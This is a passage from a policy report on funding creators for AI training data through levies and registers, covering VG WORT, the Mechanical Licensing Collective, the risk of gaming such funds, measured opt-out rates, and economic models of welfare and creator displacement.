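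A 2023 study of copying habits, by or for VG WORT, found that the scheme underpaid some kinds of text that people copy. VG WORT's *Information zur geplanten METIS Reform* (2025) sets out the remedy, which members approved in May 2025. Up to 20 per cent of the money will go to works without a pixel, as one payment per work. The author needs other evidence of circulation, such as 50 recorded sales of an e-book or publication on a website with a million sessions a year. This should help academics and people who write for large websites, but a blogger on a small site that doesn't support pixels will still get nothing.

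Small creators who do use pixels can also earn nothing. A blog with 40 posts that each get 1,000 visits earns nothing for its 40,000 visits, while a blog with one post that gets 1,500 visits earns €17.93. An ordinary blog post can't qualify with fewer visits than that, although very long texts and academic articles can.

The rules are harder still on foreign authors, because only visits from Germany count. An Argentine essayist with 100,000 readers at home and 1,000 in Germany would receive nothing. Authors who live outside the European payments area and have no bank account in it are paid by cheque, and only if they are owed at least €50 within about three years. The threshold for everyone else is €10. At the current rate, an author in Buenos Aires needs three texts to be paid, while an author in Munich needs one. Counting only German visits makes sense for a levy on copying in Germany,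 but an AI fund with the same rule would leave many of the people whose work is in the corpus unpaid, much as the registration deadlines in the Anthropic settlement excluded many books published only abroad.

Some website operators worried that the pixel might collect data about their readers. VG WORT asked the Bavarian data protection authority to examine the system, and the authority found no problem with it (VG WORT, 2013).

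### The American song register

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) started with records of use but no reliable list of owners. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 gave streaming and download services a blanket licence, which lets them use any song in return for royalties and reports of use. The MLC has collected these royalties since January 2021. It compares the reports with its register of songs and pays the owners it can identify. The MLC's *Annual Report 2025* says membership is free and open to songwriters who manage their own rights. The streaming services cover the MLC's running costs.

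Anyone can search the Mechanical Licensing Collective's register for free or download all of it for $25 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The Mechanical Licensing Collective has distributed $3bn+ to songwriters and publishers* (2025). By October 2025, the register held data on more than 50 million songs, including over six million added that year.

Billboard's *The MLC Receives Over $424M in Unmatched 'Black Box' Streaming Royalties* reports that streaming services handed the MLC a backlog of $424,384,787 in February 2021, along with records of the songs' use. A trade blog post, Interspace Music's *The money stuck in its black box gets split by market share*, says that later changes to royalty rates reduced the total to the $397 million that the MLC now reports.

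About $168 million of that still hasn't reached its owners, and payments have slowed. The MLC had paid out more than $200 million by March 2025 and reached $225 million that September, but its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) gives a total of just over $229 million. The remaining songs are probably the hardest to match.

Match rates for newer royalties started high and have improved only a little. Axios' *Major leap for streaming royalties* (2022) puts the rate at more than 87 per cent early in 2022, and by September 2025 the rate for all royalties was nearly 92 per cent. According to the MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*, the MLC matched 85 per cent of the 2025 royalties at first and 90 per cent after running the reports through the register again. It processed $943 million that year, so about $94 million remained unmatched. It distributed only 82 per cent of the year's total, presumably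 in part because some owners of matched songs hadn't claimed their shares.

Over roughly the same period, the MLC's membership grew from 17,000 to more than 74,000, with 23,000 members added in 2025, but the match rate rose by only about five percentage points. This is probably because the match rate measures the share of money matched, and large publishers had registered most of the hits early on. An AI fund could therefore report a high match rate while most small creators remained unregistered, so it should also publish the share of works and creators it has identified.

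The most contentious question is who should get the unmatched money. The law lets the MLC eventually distribute it to publishers in proportion to their market share. A publisher with a quarter of the market would get about $42 million of the remaining $168 million, mostly for songs it may have nothing to do with. Publishers must pass at least half of this money to their songwriters, but that doesn't help a songwriter who never registered. Publishers also hold 10 of the 14 voting seats on the MLC's board, a conflict of interest like the one in European societies.

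In the MLC's defence, publishers also gain when it finds songs missing from their catalogues. It was still looking for owners in February 2026, three years after it could, according to Billboard, have begun dividing the money. The US Copyright Office renewed the MLC's mandate in 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* reports that the office also recommended better database tools, fuller disclosure of match rates and more openness about investments.

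The American approach suits AI training better than the German one because it lets creators register after their works have been used. Developers have already copied most of the works that a levy would cover, and few of those works carry any label. Under the American approach, a songwriter can register after people have streamed a song and still collect if the money is still available. Under the German approach, a writer whose text had no pixel can't recover the payment later, because there is no record of visits.

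### Registering works just to get paid

Suppose a fund divides €1 million equally among a million registered texts, so each earns €1. Someone then uses a language model to write another 100,000 texts and registers them. The payment per text falls to about 91 cents, and that person collects almost €91,000. If each text is 450 tokens long and the model costs €2 per million tokens, writing all 100,000 costs €90.

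Authors could also increase their payments with simpler methods that don't need AI, such as registering the same text at several web addresses or splitting it into pieces. Under VG WORT's rules, a 3,600-character article published as two separate texts could earn twice as much if each attracted enough visits.

Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, an e-book subscription service that pays authors from a common fund, shows how quickly people adapt to a payment formula. At first, a book earned a full share once a subscriber had read 10 per cent of it, so a 30-page pamphlet qualified after three pages and a 300-page novel after 30. Many authors switched to short books and serials. In July 2015 Amazon began paying by the page instead. Some sellers then padded their books with old material and added links that took readers straight to the end, which Amazon's software could count as reading the whole book.

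Streaming royalties attract larger frauds. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with using AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to play them billions of times. They alleged that he collected more than $10 million and spread the plays over many songs to avoid detection. The MLC had become suspicious and stopped paying him in 2023. A register of owners offers little protection against this kind of fraud, because the false information is about the listeners, and the person who registers the songs may own the recordings.

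Chaimanowong offers a theoretical account of what happens when a platform can't tell human work from AI output. In his model, creators can make something themselves at a cost, generate something for free or leave. Without intervention, most choose AI, which floods some subjects and leaves others short of material. A work's income depends on how crowded its subject is:

income per work = creator's share of revenue × (demand ÷ supply)^α

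Demand is that subject's share of consumers, supply is its share of works, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and a subject has four times as much supply as demand, each work earns half what it would if the two were equal. Chaimanowong finds that by paying selected creators extra, the platform can encourage valuable human work and increase its own profit without having to detect AI. This is a useful argument against paying by volume. But each creator in the model can make at most one work, so we can learn little from it about a person who registers 100,000 works.

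### Defences and their cost to honest creators

To guard against gaming, VG WORT ignores visits that the author or publisher causes, counts each text only once per claimant even if it appears on several websites, and doesn't let anyone combine short pieces to reach the minimum length. New caps also limit each author to 0.1 per cent of the authors' money for web texts. On the 2025 total, that would be about €39,000, or roughly 2,200 texts at the current basic rate. A fraudster could use several names, but each would need a contract and a way to receive payment.

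The minimum number of visits is probably the strongest of these defences, since 100,000 generated texts would need 150 million visits from Germany, but it also costs small bloggers the most. Spotify set a similar minimum in 2024, when it stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. Caps do less harm because they affect only people who already earn a good deal.

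Funds can easily exclude AI output in their rules, but the exclusion is hard to enforce. The German visual artists' society VG Bild-Kunst added a definition of a work to its distribution plan in 2024, so that members can't register AI products or receive money for them. Chaimanowong notes that existing detectors often fail on output from unfamiliar models, and that a screenshot can remove some of the labels that AI companies attach. A fund that applied a detector strictly would also deny payment to some people who wrote every word themselves. It could ask for drafts in suspicious cases, though few amateur writers keep them.

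AI training poses an extra difficulty because a crawler may copy a page that no person has read. A fund could pay only for documents that remain after a developer removes duplicates and junk, but it would need the developer's records. It could also set a cut-off date. Nobody can now add text to a corpus collected in 2023, so payments for past training would be much safer from mass-produced text than payments for future training. Fraudsters could still claim other people's old pages, and new writers would have to wait for a separate payment.

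### What a register adds to provenance

A register records claims of ownership, some of which are wrong. If two authors claim the same text, VG WORT can withhold the disputed money until they agree or a court decides. If neither happens within three years, VG WORT can share the money among other claimants. A register could also hold licence terms and opt-outs, so developers would not have to search every copy of a work for them.

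Registering or labelling a work can't show that a developer trained a model on it. VG WORT's visit counts, which depend on an image loading, wouldn't reliably show even that a crawler had copied the work, since many crawlers save a page without loading its images. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) argue that many tools each solve part of the wider provenance problem but no complete system exists, and that information about sources often disappears when people combine datasets. They want creators to label their works and developers to document what they use in a common format.

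Germany already has one piece of such a system. Each pixel's code is in the web page's source, so a developer could copy it into the training log before discarding everything except the text. VG WORT could then look up the owner as it does when someone visits the page. This would cover at most the 38.9 million tagged texts, and it would work only if developers were required to keep the code and report it.

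## How a levy would change the decision to opt out

European copyright owners who object to AI training can already opt out, but those who leave their works in get nothing. A levy would pay owners who stay in, so opting out would mean giving up that payment. How many would still opt out depends on what they could earn elsewhere, how much they care about control, and whether they make the decision themselves.

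### How many owners refuse now

The most useful figures for images come from LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion captioned pictures from the web. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of its images were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. Peukert reports in his study for the European Parliament that about 2 per cent of rightsholders had opted out of training and about 0.07 per cent had opted in, so almost 98 per cent had done neither. A small number of owners, such as stock-photo sites, account for most of the opt-outs, so the share of individual photographers who have opted out is probably well below 2 per cent.

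The 2 per cent figure may understate how many owners would like a say or a fee. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found watermarks, which can signal that an owner wants control, on 176 of 1,308 random images from LAION-5B, or 13 per cent. However, a watermark isn't a machine-readable opt-out, and some are only logos.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports the newest measurements for websites, from a crawl of 3.4 million German, Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian sites in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30 per cent of sites opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent on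 the Slovak list from Common Crawl.

Popular sites opt out far more often than others. Depending on the country, sites on a worldwide popularity list were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the world's million most visited sites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data, compared with about 25 per cent of the top thousand. The rate also varied with the type of site.

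| Type of site | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| Education | 9.0% |
| Entertainment; news and politics | Over 14% |
| News outlets with reliability ratings | 34.2% |
| – rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| – rated low for factual reporting | 3.7% |

(The last three rows come from a separate list of 3,668 news outlets.)

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used archived robots.txt files to track reputable news sites. The share that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share stayed below 10 per cent.

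Some of these publishers block crawlers as a way to sell access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, and they attribute such exceptions to licensing deals. However, a robots.txt file can't include a price. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a format that could include one, notes that GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often forbid by name and the one they most often expressly allow.

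### Who makes the decision

Many owners who appear to have refused never made a choice. In August or September 2026, Shoptet, which runs mainly Czech and Slovak online shops, began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that permits search but forbids AI training. Shop owners can change the setting, but when Lawenda looked in October, about 60 per cent of the Czech shops still had the line. Without this default, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84 per cent instead of 3.82 per cent.

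Few website owners opt out when they have to switch the setting on themselves. Lawenda found that at most 2.1 per cent of the sites using Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, had turned on its ready-made robots.txt file. For the website builder Squarespace, the figure was 0.19 per cent. Some owners may not mind AI training, and others may never have seen the setting. In a 2025 study of 203 professional artists, Liu and colleagues found strong demand for tools such as robots.txt but little technical knowledge of them. Many of the artists had no control over the file on their own site.

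Photographers who sell through agencies have even less control. Robert Kneschke, who estimated Shutterstock's payments to contributors, sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from a stock agency's website. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, only the agency could opt out in that case, and the court accepted that he could rely on the reservation in the agency's terms of use. But Westphal and Preiss (2025) report in *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules* that the appeal judges considered the opt-out invalid because it was not machine-readable.

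Collecting societies can also opt out on behalf of their members. A study by the EU's intellectual property office, summarised by LexBlog, found that a society or publisher may be able to do so under an explicit mandate, under its existing management of the reproduction right, or through implied authority. The French music society SACEM announced an opt-out for its whole repertoire in 2023. A survey of robots.txt files misses announcements like this, so opt-outs may be much more common in music than on the web in general.

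### When refusing pays better than the fund

An owner gains by reserving works when

expected licence income − bargaining cost + value of control > fund payment

The value of control is what the owner would pay just to have the right to say no. The calculations below apply this rule to invented figures.

Suppose an author would get €72 from the fund, as in the earlier example of a 5 per cent levy, and no developer is offering a licence. The first two terms are zero, so the author opts out only if control is worth more than €72. Now suppose the fund offers a publisher €2 million, but the publisher could instead sell its archive for €5 million after spending €0.5 million on negotiations. It gains €2.5 million by opting out, even if it places no value on control.

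The publisher's €5 million deal might fall through. If the publisher has to leave the fund first and can't return, it needs more than a 50 per cent chance of success, because half of €5 million minus the €0.5 million in costs equals the €2 million it would get from the fund. If it can return after a failed negotiation, it risks only the €0.5 million, so a chance of just over one in six is enough. A fund could therefore reduce speculative departures by making owners stay out for several years, but that rule would also penalise an author who opted out by mistake.

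A fund also raises the lowest price a publisher would accept in a private deal. The publisher would refuse any offer below €2.5 million, since the fund pays €2 million without negotiation. Without a fund, it might accept anything above €0.5 million. Owners of valuable archives therefore benefit from a fund even if they never take money from it.

Actual opt-out rates don't measure how much owners value control. Peukert uses the LAION figures to estimate the cost of opting out in his economic model, but the 2 per cent rate could come from owners who lose little by being included and can opt out easily, or from owners who lose a lot but find opting out difficult. He can calculate only the difference between the cost of opting out and the harm of being included, and he assumes the harm is zero. A levy might have little effect on the first group, whereas many in the second might opt out if the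 form were simple.

### The same two owners under three rules

| Rule | Author | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, no payment | Gets nothing either way | Opts out and earns €4.5 million |
| Payment only for those who stay in | Gets €72 unless control is worth more | Opts out and earns €4.5 million instead of €2 million |
| Payment, no opt-out | Gets €72 | Gets €2 million, or restricts access to its site |

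The first rule is roughly the present European one. Authors who opt out lose no fund payment, so even a slight preference for control is reason enough, and the model predicts that most would do so. Few do, which suggests that effort, ignorance and fear of losing readers matter a great deal. *terms.txt* describes Cloudflare's view that a small site has to choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. Biga defends the first rule because it lets owners keep control without making developers negotiate over every work. He also warns that mandatory fees introduced too early could damage the industry that creators hope will pay them. But this concern about lost revenue matters little to the author in the table, who gets nothing now.

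### Losing the most valuable works

The German plan is close to the second rule. Payment should persuade most small owners to stay, but few of them have opted out. If 2 per cent of rightsholders in a dataset have done so, payment can bring back at most that 2 per cent. It does nothing to keep the publisher with a €5 million offer. The fund could hold nearly all the works by number and still lack the newspapers, picture archives and music catalogues that developers want most.

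A large developer could still buy access to these works for training, because the publisher opts out to license its archive. A start-up that can't afford €5 million would pay the levy and go without the archive.

How many such owners leave depends on what happens to their share of the money. Suppose a levy raises €20 million, which ten publishers split equally, and each could earn €4.5 million outside the fund after costs. If the levy stays the same when a publisher leaves, the others get more. With five left, each receives €4 million, so another leaves. With four left, each receives €5 million, so those four stay. If the levy instead falls by €2 million with each departure, the remaining publishers still receive €2 million each, and all ten leave. A fixed levy keeps more owners in, but developers then pay both the full levy and six private fees. The example assumes that every publisher can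 find a buyer, which is unlikely if their archives overlap.

Default opt-outs would cause a different problem. If opting out means losing the payment, Shoptet's setting would cost its customers money, including those who have never seen it. The fund could ask each claimant whether to honour an opt-out set by a platform. The same question arises when an agency opts out to sell its own licence, because a photographer could lose the fund's payment and depend entirely on whatever share of the deal the agency passes on.

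### Moving works behind paywalls

Under the third rule, as in Open Future's plan, the publisher can refuse only by putting its articles behind a paywall. In the example, it would then gain €2.5 million by licensing them privately. If free access to the articles brings in €1 million a year from advertising and new subscribers, the publisher is better off adding the paywall, but if free access brings in €3 million, it will keep the articles open.

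An illustrator who needs an open website to find clients is more like the second case, but with smaller sums. Readers also lose out when a newspaper puts its free pages behind a paywall. The Indian plan gives owners less reason to add a paywall, because a developer might gain the right to train on paywalled articles by buying a subscription.

Paywalls for crawlers can also spread without a levy. Wolters Kluwer warns that machine-readable opt-outs could lead to new intermediaries who charge for each visit to the open web. A compulsory payment could reduce the need for such charges if it satisfied site owners, but €72 may not be enough to satisfy them.

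Creators who can't refuse may also publish less. Peukert cites a study of Unsplash, a platform for free photographs, where uploads fell by roughly 20 per cent after the company released images for commercial AI use. Those photographers were unpaid, so a levy might have kept some of them uploading, but it wouldn't have restored their choice. The study doesn't establish whether they objected to not being paid, not being asked for permission, or the prospect of competition from AI.

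### When payment costs creators their customers

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells the work of two creators of different quality and also offers an AI system trained on that work. In the model, each creator's work suits some customers' tastes better than others, while the AI, once trained on both creators' work, can match every customer's taste exactly.

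In the model, the platform first sets one price for the work of both creators and another for AI output. Each creator then decides whether to stay, which has a fixed cost. Finally, customers choose what to buy. Luo and colleagues compare two arrangements.

Without payment for training data, creators who want to sell on the platform have to let it train on their work. The weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs. If she left, the platform would lose her data and the AI would get worse, so the platform keeps the price of human work low enough for her to find customers.

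With payment, creators may opt out of training, and those who contribute split a percentage of the AI revenue equally. Both creators contribute, because one who opted out alone would lose her share of that revenue without gaining any customers. The weaker creator's share now covers her costs, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of human work, and most of the customers still buying it switch to AI.

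The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, scaled up to 1,000 customers and converted into euros. Creators receive 30 per cent of the revenue from their own sales. In the last column, they also share 30 per cent of the AI revenue.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | €27.50 | €35.10 | €62.50 |
| Price of AI output | – | €55 | €55 |
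| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | €500 | €0 | €7,100 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | €2,600 | €2,800 | €8,100 |
| Platform's profit | €10,600 | €42,900 | €38,900 |
| Consumer surplus | €9,800 | €6,200 | €300 |
| Total surplus | €23,500 | €51,900 | €54,400 |

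Consumer surplus is the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. Payment leaves both creators much better off, although the weaker one loses all her customers and the stronger one loses most of hers. The total rises because AI output suits the customers who switch better than the work they bought before. These customers don't benefit, because the platform charges them everything the output is worth to them. In this example the platform also loses, so it wouldn't introduce the payment voluntarily, though it might if creators' costs were higher.

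The two arrangements differ more as AI improves. The platform raises the price of AI output under both, and human sales stay the same if creators are not paid for training. If they are paid, the platform also keeps raising the price of human work until AI serves every customer and both creators earn money only from training.

These results depend on strong assumptions:

- One platform controls both prices, and the creators have nowhere else to sell.
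- The platform's AI earns nothing unless it trains on their work.
- A creator who leaves takes her data with her.
- Customers can get exactly what they want from the AI with little effort.

Luo and colleagues relax the last assumption and find that the weaker creator regains some customers if prompting becomes difficult enough. They acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if the platform can keep using old data after a creator leaves.

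Most of the model's assumptions fit a general levy poorly. OpenAI doesn't set the price of novels, and a novelist who stops writing can't remove earlier books from a developer's corpus. Novelists therefore lack the protection that payment removes in the model, and AI could take their readers whether or not a fund pays them. The warning is more relevant to stock-photo sites, which sell pictures made by people alongside AI output. Even money from an outside fund could weaken such a site's reason to protect its contributors' sales, because the fund would cover the contributors' costs.

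The model also predicts that all creators would refuse unpaid training if they could do so without losing anything, so Luo and colleagues give them no right to refuse in the unpaid arrangement. On the real web, only 1 to 4 per cent of ordinary sites refuse. Real creators are less attentive than those in the model, so the default might influence their behaviour more than the size of the payment does.

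### Licences that include everyone by default

Extended collective licences already combine inclusion by default with payment. A collecting society that represents many copyright owners in a field agrees a licence with a user, and the law extends it to similar owners who never joined the society. Those owners can claim payment or opt out. The Nordic countries have used such licences since the 1960s, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets other member states adopt them if owners can exclude their works easily and at any time.

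Systematic counts of opt-outs are scarce. The best-known large example is Norway's Bokhylla, the National Library's online service that lets people in Norway read a large collection of older books, including many still in copyright. The library pays the collecting society Kopinor, and copyright owners can withdraw their books, though they have withdrawn only a small minority. But Norwegian authors were deciding whether people could read their old books, which most authors want. More of them might refuse to let their books be used to train a commercial model.

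The proposed Google Books settlement in the United States met more resistance. It would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books it had scanned and share the revenue with their owners, unless the owners opted out. About 6,800 authors and publishers did, a small fraction of those covered. Judge Denny Chin still considered that a very large number, and he rejected the settlement in 2011, partly because he thought it should cover only owners who opted in.

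Low opt-out rates under these licences are weak evidence of consent. Most Shoptet shops kept a default setting that forbids AI training, and most Squarespace sites kept one that allows it. Most of these users probably never thought about the setting, which is a likelier explanation than Czech shopkeepers and Squarespace's customers holding opposite views about AI. A fund that included everyone by default could therefore expect few creators to opt out, but it couldn't treat that as evidence of their support.

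Organised creators can also reject such a scheme before it starts. In November 2024, Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree to allow extended collective licences for training AI models. Creators' groups protested, even though individual rights holders could have opted out, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

### Payment without consent

Payment does not address some creators' objections to AI training. Lamb, Brown and Grossman (2024), in *Precarity and Solidarity*, surveyed 137 professional fiction writers in May 2024. The writers whose answers they analysed in depth considered generative AI ethically unacceptable because developers had trained it on copyrighted work without authorisation. They also thought it did nothing for their goals as writers and threatened their industry. Someone who believes this may see a payment from an AI fund as an attempt to buy approval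 for something harmful.

The survey doesn't show how common this view is among writers. Lamb and colleagues recruited participants through online communities and personal contacts, and 63 per cent of them identified as LGBTQ+, far more than among writers in general. The detailed analysis covered only 16 people, all of them queer and disabled. Even among writers who were not both queer and disabled, 52 per cent described the effects of generative AI as very negative, compared with 72 per cent among those who were. Lamb and colleagues didn't test whether an offer of payment would change anyone's mind.

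A much larger survey, run by the British authors' society ALCS in 2024, received more than 13,000 replies from its members. About nine in ten thought developers should ask permission before training on their work, and about four in five would want to join a collective licence if case-by-case permission wasn't practical. But a society they had chosen to join could still refuse a licence on their behalf, which a statutory levy wouldn't allow.

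The usual reply to the consent objection is that refusing rarely earns an individual anything, because developers negotiate with large archives, not with the owner of one novel. The median participant in Lamb and colleagues' survey earned $1,500 a year from writing, so even €72 would add about a twentieth. This is a good reason for most authors to join a fund, but not for someone who would refuse at any price. The corpus can also easily do without one novel, which is a reason to let its author leave.

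A fund loses little when owners refuse on principle, since such refusals are probably few and mostly concern individual works. It loses more when owners leave to get a better price. A fund could discourage these departures by letting owners withhold works only from all developers or from none. The author who objects on principle could still refuse, but the publisher could no longer sell its archive to one company while withholding it from the rest, so it would leave only if control itself were worth more than €2 million. Large publishers would resist this rule because it would end their private training deals, and they could cite the European Parliament's March resolution, which favours negotiated licences.

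## Effects on the diversity of training data and on alignment

A levy affects which existing works developers can use for training, because owners may opt out or put up paywalls. It may also affect which new works people make and share. Either change could alter the training corpus and, in turn, how a model behaves.

Researchers have studied some of these links separately: how photographers reacted when a company released their pictures for AI use without paying them, how a small language model performs when trained without opted-out websites, and how particular texts change a model's choices. But nobody has measured whether payment would bring more varied work into a corpus, or whether a model trained on that corpus would be better aligned.

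### Photographers at Unsplash

The best evidence on new works comes from Unsplash, the free photo platform. In the summer of 2020, it released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to develop AI. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with photographers who didn't. The May 2025 version covers 8,298 accounts with pictures in the dataset and 3,754 without.

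After the release, monthly uploads by photographers in the dataset fell relative to the comparison group, by about 40 per cent in the 2024 version and about 38 per cent in the 2025 version. Accounts in the dataset were only about 0.8 percentage points less likely to remain on the platform, so most of the fall came from people who stayed and uploaded less. Professionals and successful photographers cut back more than amateurs.

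The new pictures also became less varied and less novel, mostly because the mix of people uploading changed, not because individual photographers changed their style. For AI training, the loss of variety may matter more than the loss of volume, because Unsplash already had about six million images.

The release had no effect on what the same photographers posted on Instagram. They evidently kept taking pictures but gave fewer of them to Unsplash, so the study is much better evidence about sharing work than about creating it. Its estimates also depend on the assumption that uploads by the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This is less certain than in a randomised trial because Unsplash chose the pictures in the release.

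Peukert's figure of roughly 20 per cent, given earlier, covers only part of this fall. If uploads start at 100, they dropped to about 65 after the release and to about 51 after August 2022, when generative AI services became available. His figure, more exactly 21 per cent, is the drop from 65 to 51, while the total fall by then was about 49 per cent.

Peukert also notes that studies of other image platforms found similar effects of about 20 per cent. This is partly a coincidence, because the figures match only if one ignores the first and larger fall at Unsplash. Artists on some of the other platforms also faced new competition from AI pictures, which gave them a separate reason to contribute less. One of the studies found that contributions rose on a rival platform that had banned AI, so some of the missing work had probably moved there.

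Because Unsplash paid nobody, the experiment can't show whether payment would reverse the effect. People who were already giving their pictures away may care more about credit, or about who uses their work, than about money.

There is some evidence from other settings that creators respond to money. Peukert cites research showing that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it, and that composers wrote more and better operas in the parts of Italy where Napoleon introduced copyright. But longer copyright terms for existing works have mostly raised prices and produced little or no new work. An AI fund is therefore more likely to increase variety if creators expect it to pay for their future works and the payments are large enough to notice.

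### Peukert's welfare model

Peukert combines the two routes in an economic model. It compares legal regimes by total welfare, which is the gain to users, AI companies and creators, minus the cost of making extra works and running the payment system. The value of AI to its users is

value = stock of works × (share available)^2.88 × (freshness)^0.5

The share of works available measures how representative the corpus is. If owners withhold 2 per cent of works, the value falls by about 6 per cent, because 0.98 to the power 2.88 is 0.94. If they withhold 10 per cent, it falls by about 26 per cent.

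Freshness is the number of new works divided by the number needed to offset the ageing of old ones, capped at 1. Peukert assumes that the stock loses 1.5 per cent of its usefulness each month, and uses the 21 per cent fall at Unsplash as the effect of unpaid AI training on new works. That leaves freshness at 0.79 and lowers the value of AI by about 11 per cent. Better AI attracts more users and benefits each of them more, so welfare rises roughly with the square of AI's value and here falls by about 21 per cent.

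The model produces this ranking, using American data on what people would accept to give up AI.

| Legal regime | Total welfare a year |
|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best royalty rate | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Free exception | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion |
| Licensing market on the best terms for creators | $63.6 billion |

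Europe's present rule comes fourth because it lets owners withdraw works and does not fund new ones. Under the statutory licence, users get $96.7 billion of the benefit. Creators receive about $2.2 billion, but nearly all of it covers the cost of the extra works, leaving them only $3 million better off. They would gain $32.2 billion in the licensing market with equal bargaining power, so the ranking is a poor guide to which rule creators should prefer.

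The best royalty is the lowest one that restores the needed supply of new works. A higher rate raises prices for users without improving the AI. A rate that is slightly too low does more damage than one that is slightly too high, because any shortfall reduces the number of new works, while a small overpayment mostly moves money from users to creators. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err on the high side.

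He calls this royalty modest, but his figures imply a rate of about 51 per cent of revenue. Administration costs $243 million, or 10 per cent of what AI companies pay, so the companies pay $2.43 billion and keep about $2.3 billion. Under the model's formulas, the price of AI roughly doubles, but users lose less than 3 per cent of their benefit because the price starts at about 1 per cent of the most any user would pay.

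The levies that governments and scholars are discussing would raise far less than the required $2.43 billion. In the market Peukert models, a 5 per cent levy brings in about $100 million, or 4 per cent of that sum, and would raise the full amount only if revenue reached about $49 billion. AI companies earn much more now than when he collected his data, so a low rate may eventually be enough, but his model doesn't support the idea that any small levy would be enough.

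The required sum is close to arbitrary. Peukert takes the cost of a work from an estimate of what it cost to produce a song in 2011. He also sets the stock of works at about 404, the same number as the highest price in his estimate of demand. The number of new works that users must pay for, and hence the royalty, depends on this choice of units. He stresses that his results illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice.

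### How far the ranking depends on its assumptions

The result depends most on the assumption that creators respond to pay. The statutory licence beats Europe's present rule by $24.9 billion, of which $5.9 billion comes from ending opt-outs (the difference between the two exceptions in the table) and $19 billion from new works that the payments encourage. If creators did not respond to the payments, a levy would do no better than a free exception, and slightly worse once users had paid the levy and its administrative costs.

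The model also assumes that the fund pays only for works that creators wouldn't otherwise have made. A real fund can't identify those works. If it paid the production cost of every new work, including the 79 per cent that creators would have made anyway, it would need nearly five times as much money.

The assumption of full access also has a large effect. The earlier example of the publisher that can't refuse suggests that some owners would put their works behind paywalls. If they withheld 5 per cent of all works, the value of AI would fall by 14 per cent and welfare by 26 per cent, to about $73.5 billion, just below its level under the present rule. Some owners might also use paywalls under a free exception, so this comparison slightly understates the levy's relative benefit. Still, Peukert's definition of the statutory licence assumes full access, which a levy would have to achieve in practice.

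Running costs have little effect on welfare because they are small beside the benefit to users. The formulas suggest that if these costs took half the money instead of a tenth, welfare would fall by only about $2 billion and the statutory licence would still rank first. But creators' payments would fall by almost half at the same levy rate.

The licensing market comes second in the simulation because creators charge too much, not because works are missing. Peukert warns that such markets leave developers short of data because so few rightsholders opt in, but in the simulation the royalties are so large that nearly everyone joins. Administration costs of $3.8 billion imply payments of about $38 billion, or 97 per cent of AI revenue. Actual deals are far smaller, with Peukert putting the total value of agreements between AI developers and content providers at at least $300 million by September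 2025.

The case for a statutory licence is therefore weaker than its $14.2 billion lead over the licensing market suggests. The model is still useful because it separates payment for existing works, which doesn't create more of them, from payment that might encourage new ones. Most proposed funds would divide their money according to works already in the corpus.

### What models lose without opted-out works

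Peukert derived his exponent of 2.88 from how the works in the image dataset LAION-5B fall into groups of similar content, not from testing models. Tests of language models so far suggest that missing works do less harm than his estimate implies.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares language models trained with and without data from websites that exclude AI crawlers in robots.txt. The researchers call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. They found no significant gap overall, but leaving out the major publishers lowered performance in biomedicine. The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers don't know whether the result would hold for larger models or if many more sites opted out.

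General knowledge probably survives opt-outs because many pages repeat it, but specialist and unique material is harder to replace. Peukert cites a 2025 study in which language models answered questions about copyrighted books better if the books had been in their training data. These results suggest that the loss from opt-outs depends more on which works disappear than on how many, which a single exponent for all works can't capture.

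Opt-outs change the mix of training data. Lawenda cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 domains that supply the most text to three AI corpora, but on only 3.4 per cent of a random sample of domains. He adds that about 60 per cent of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with about 9 per cent of misinformation sites, and that popularity alone doesn't explain the difference.

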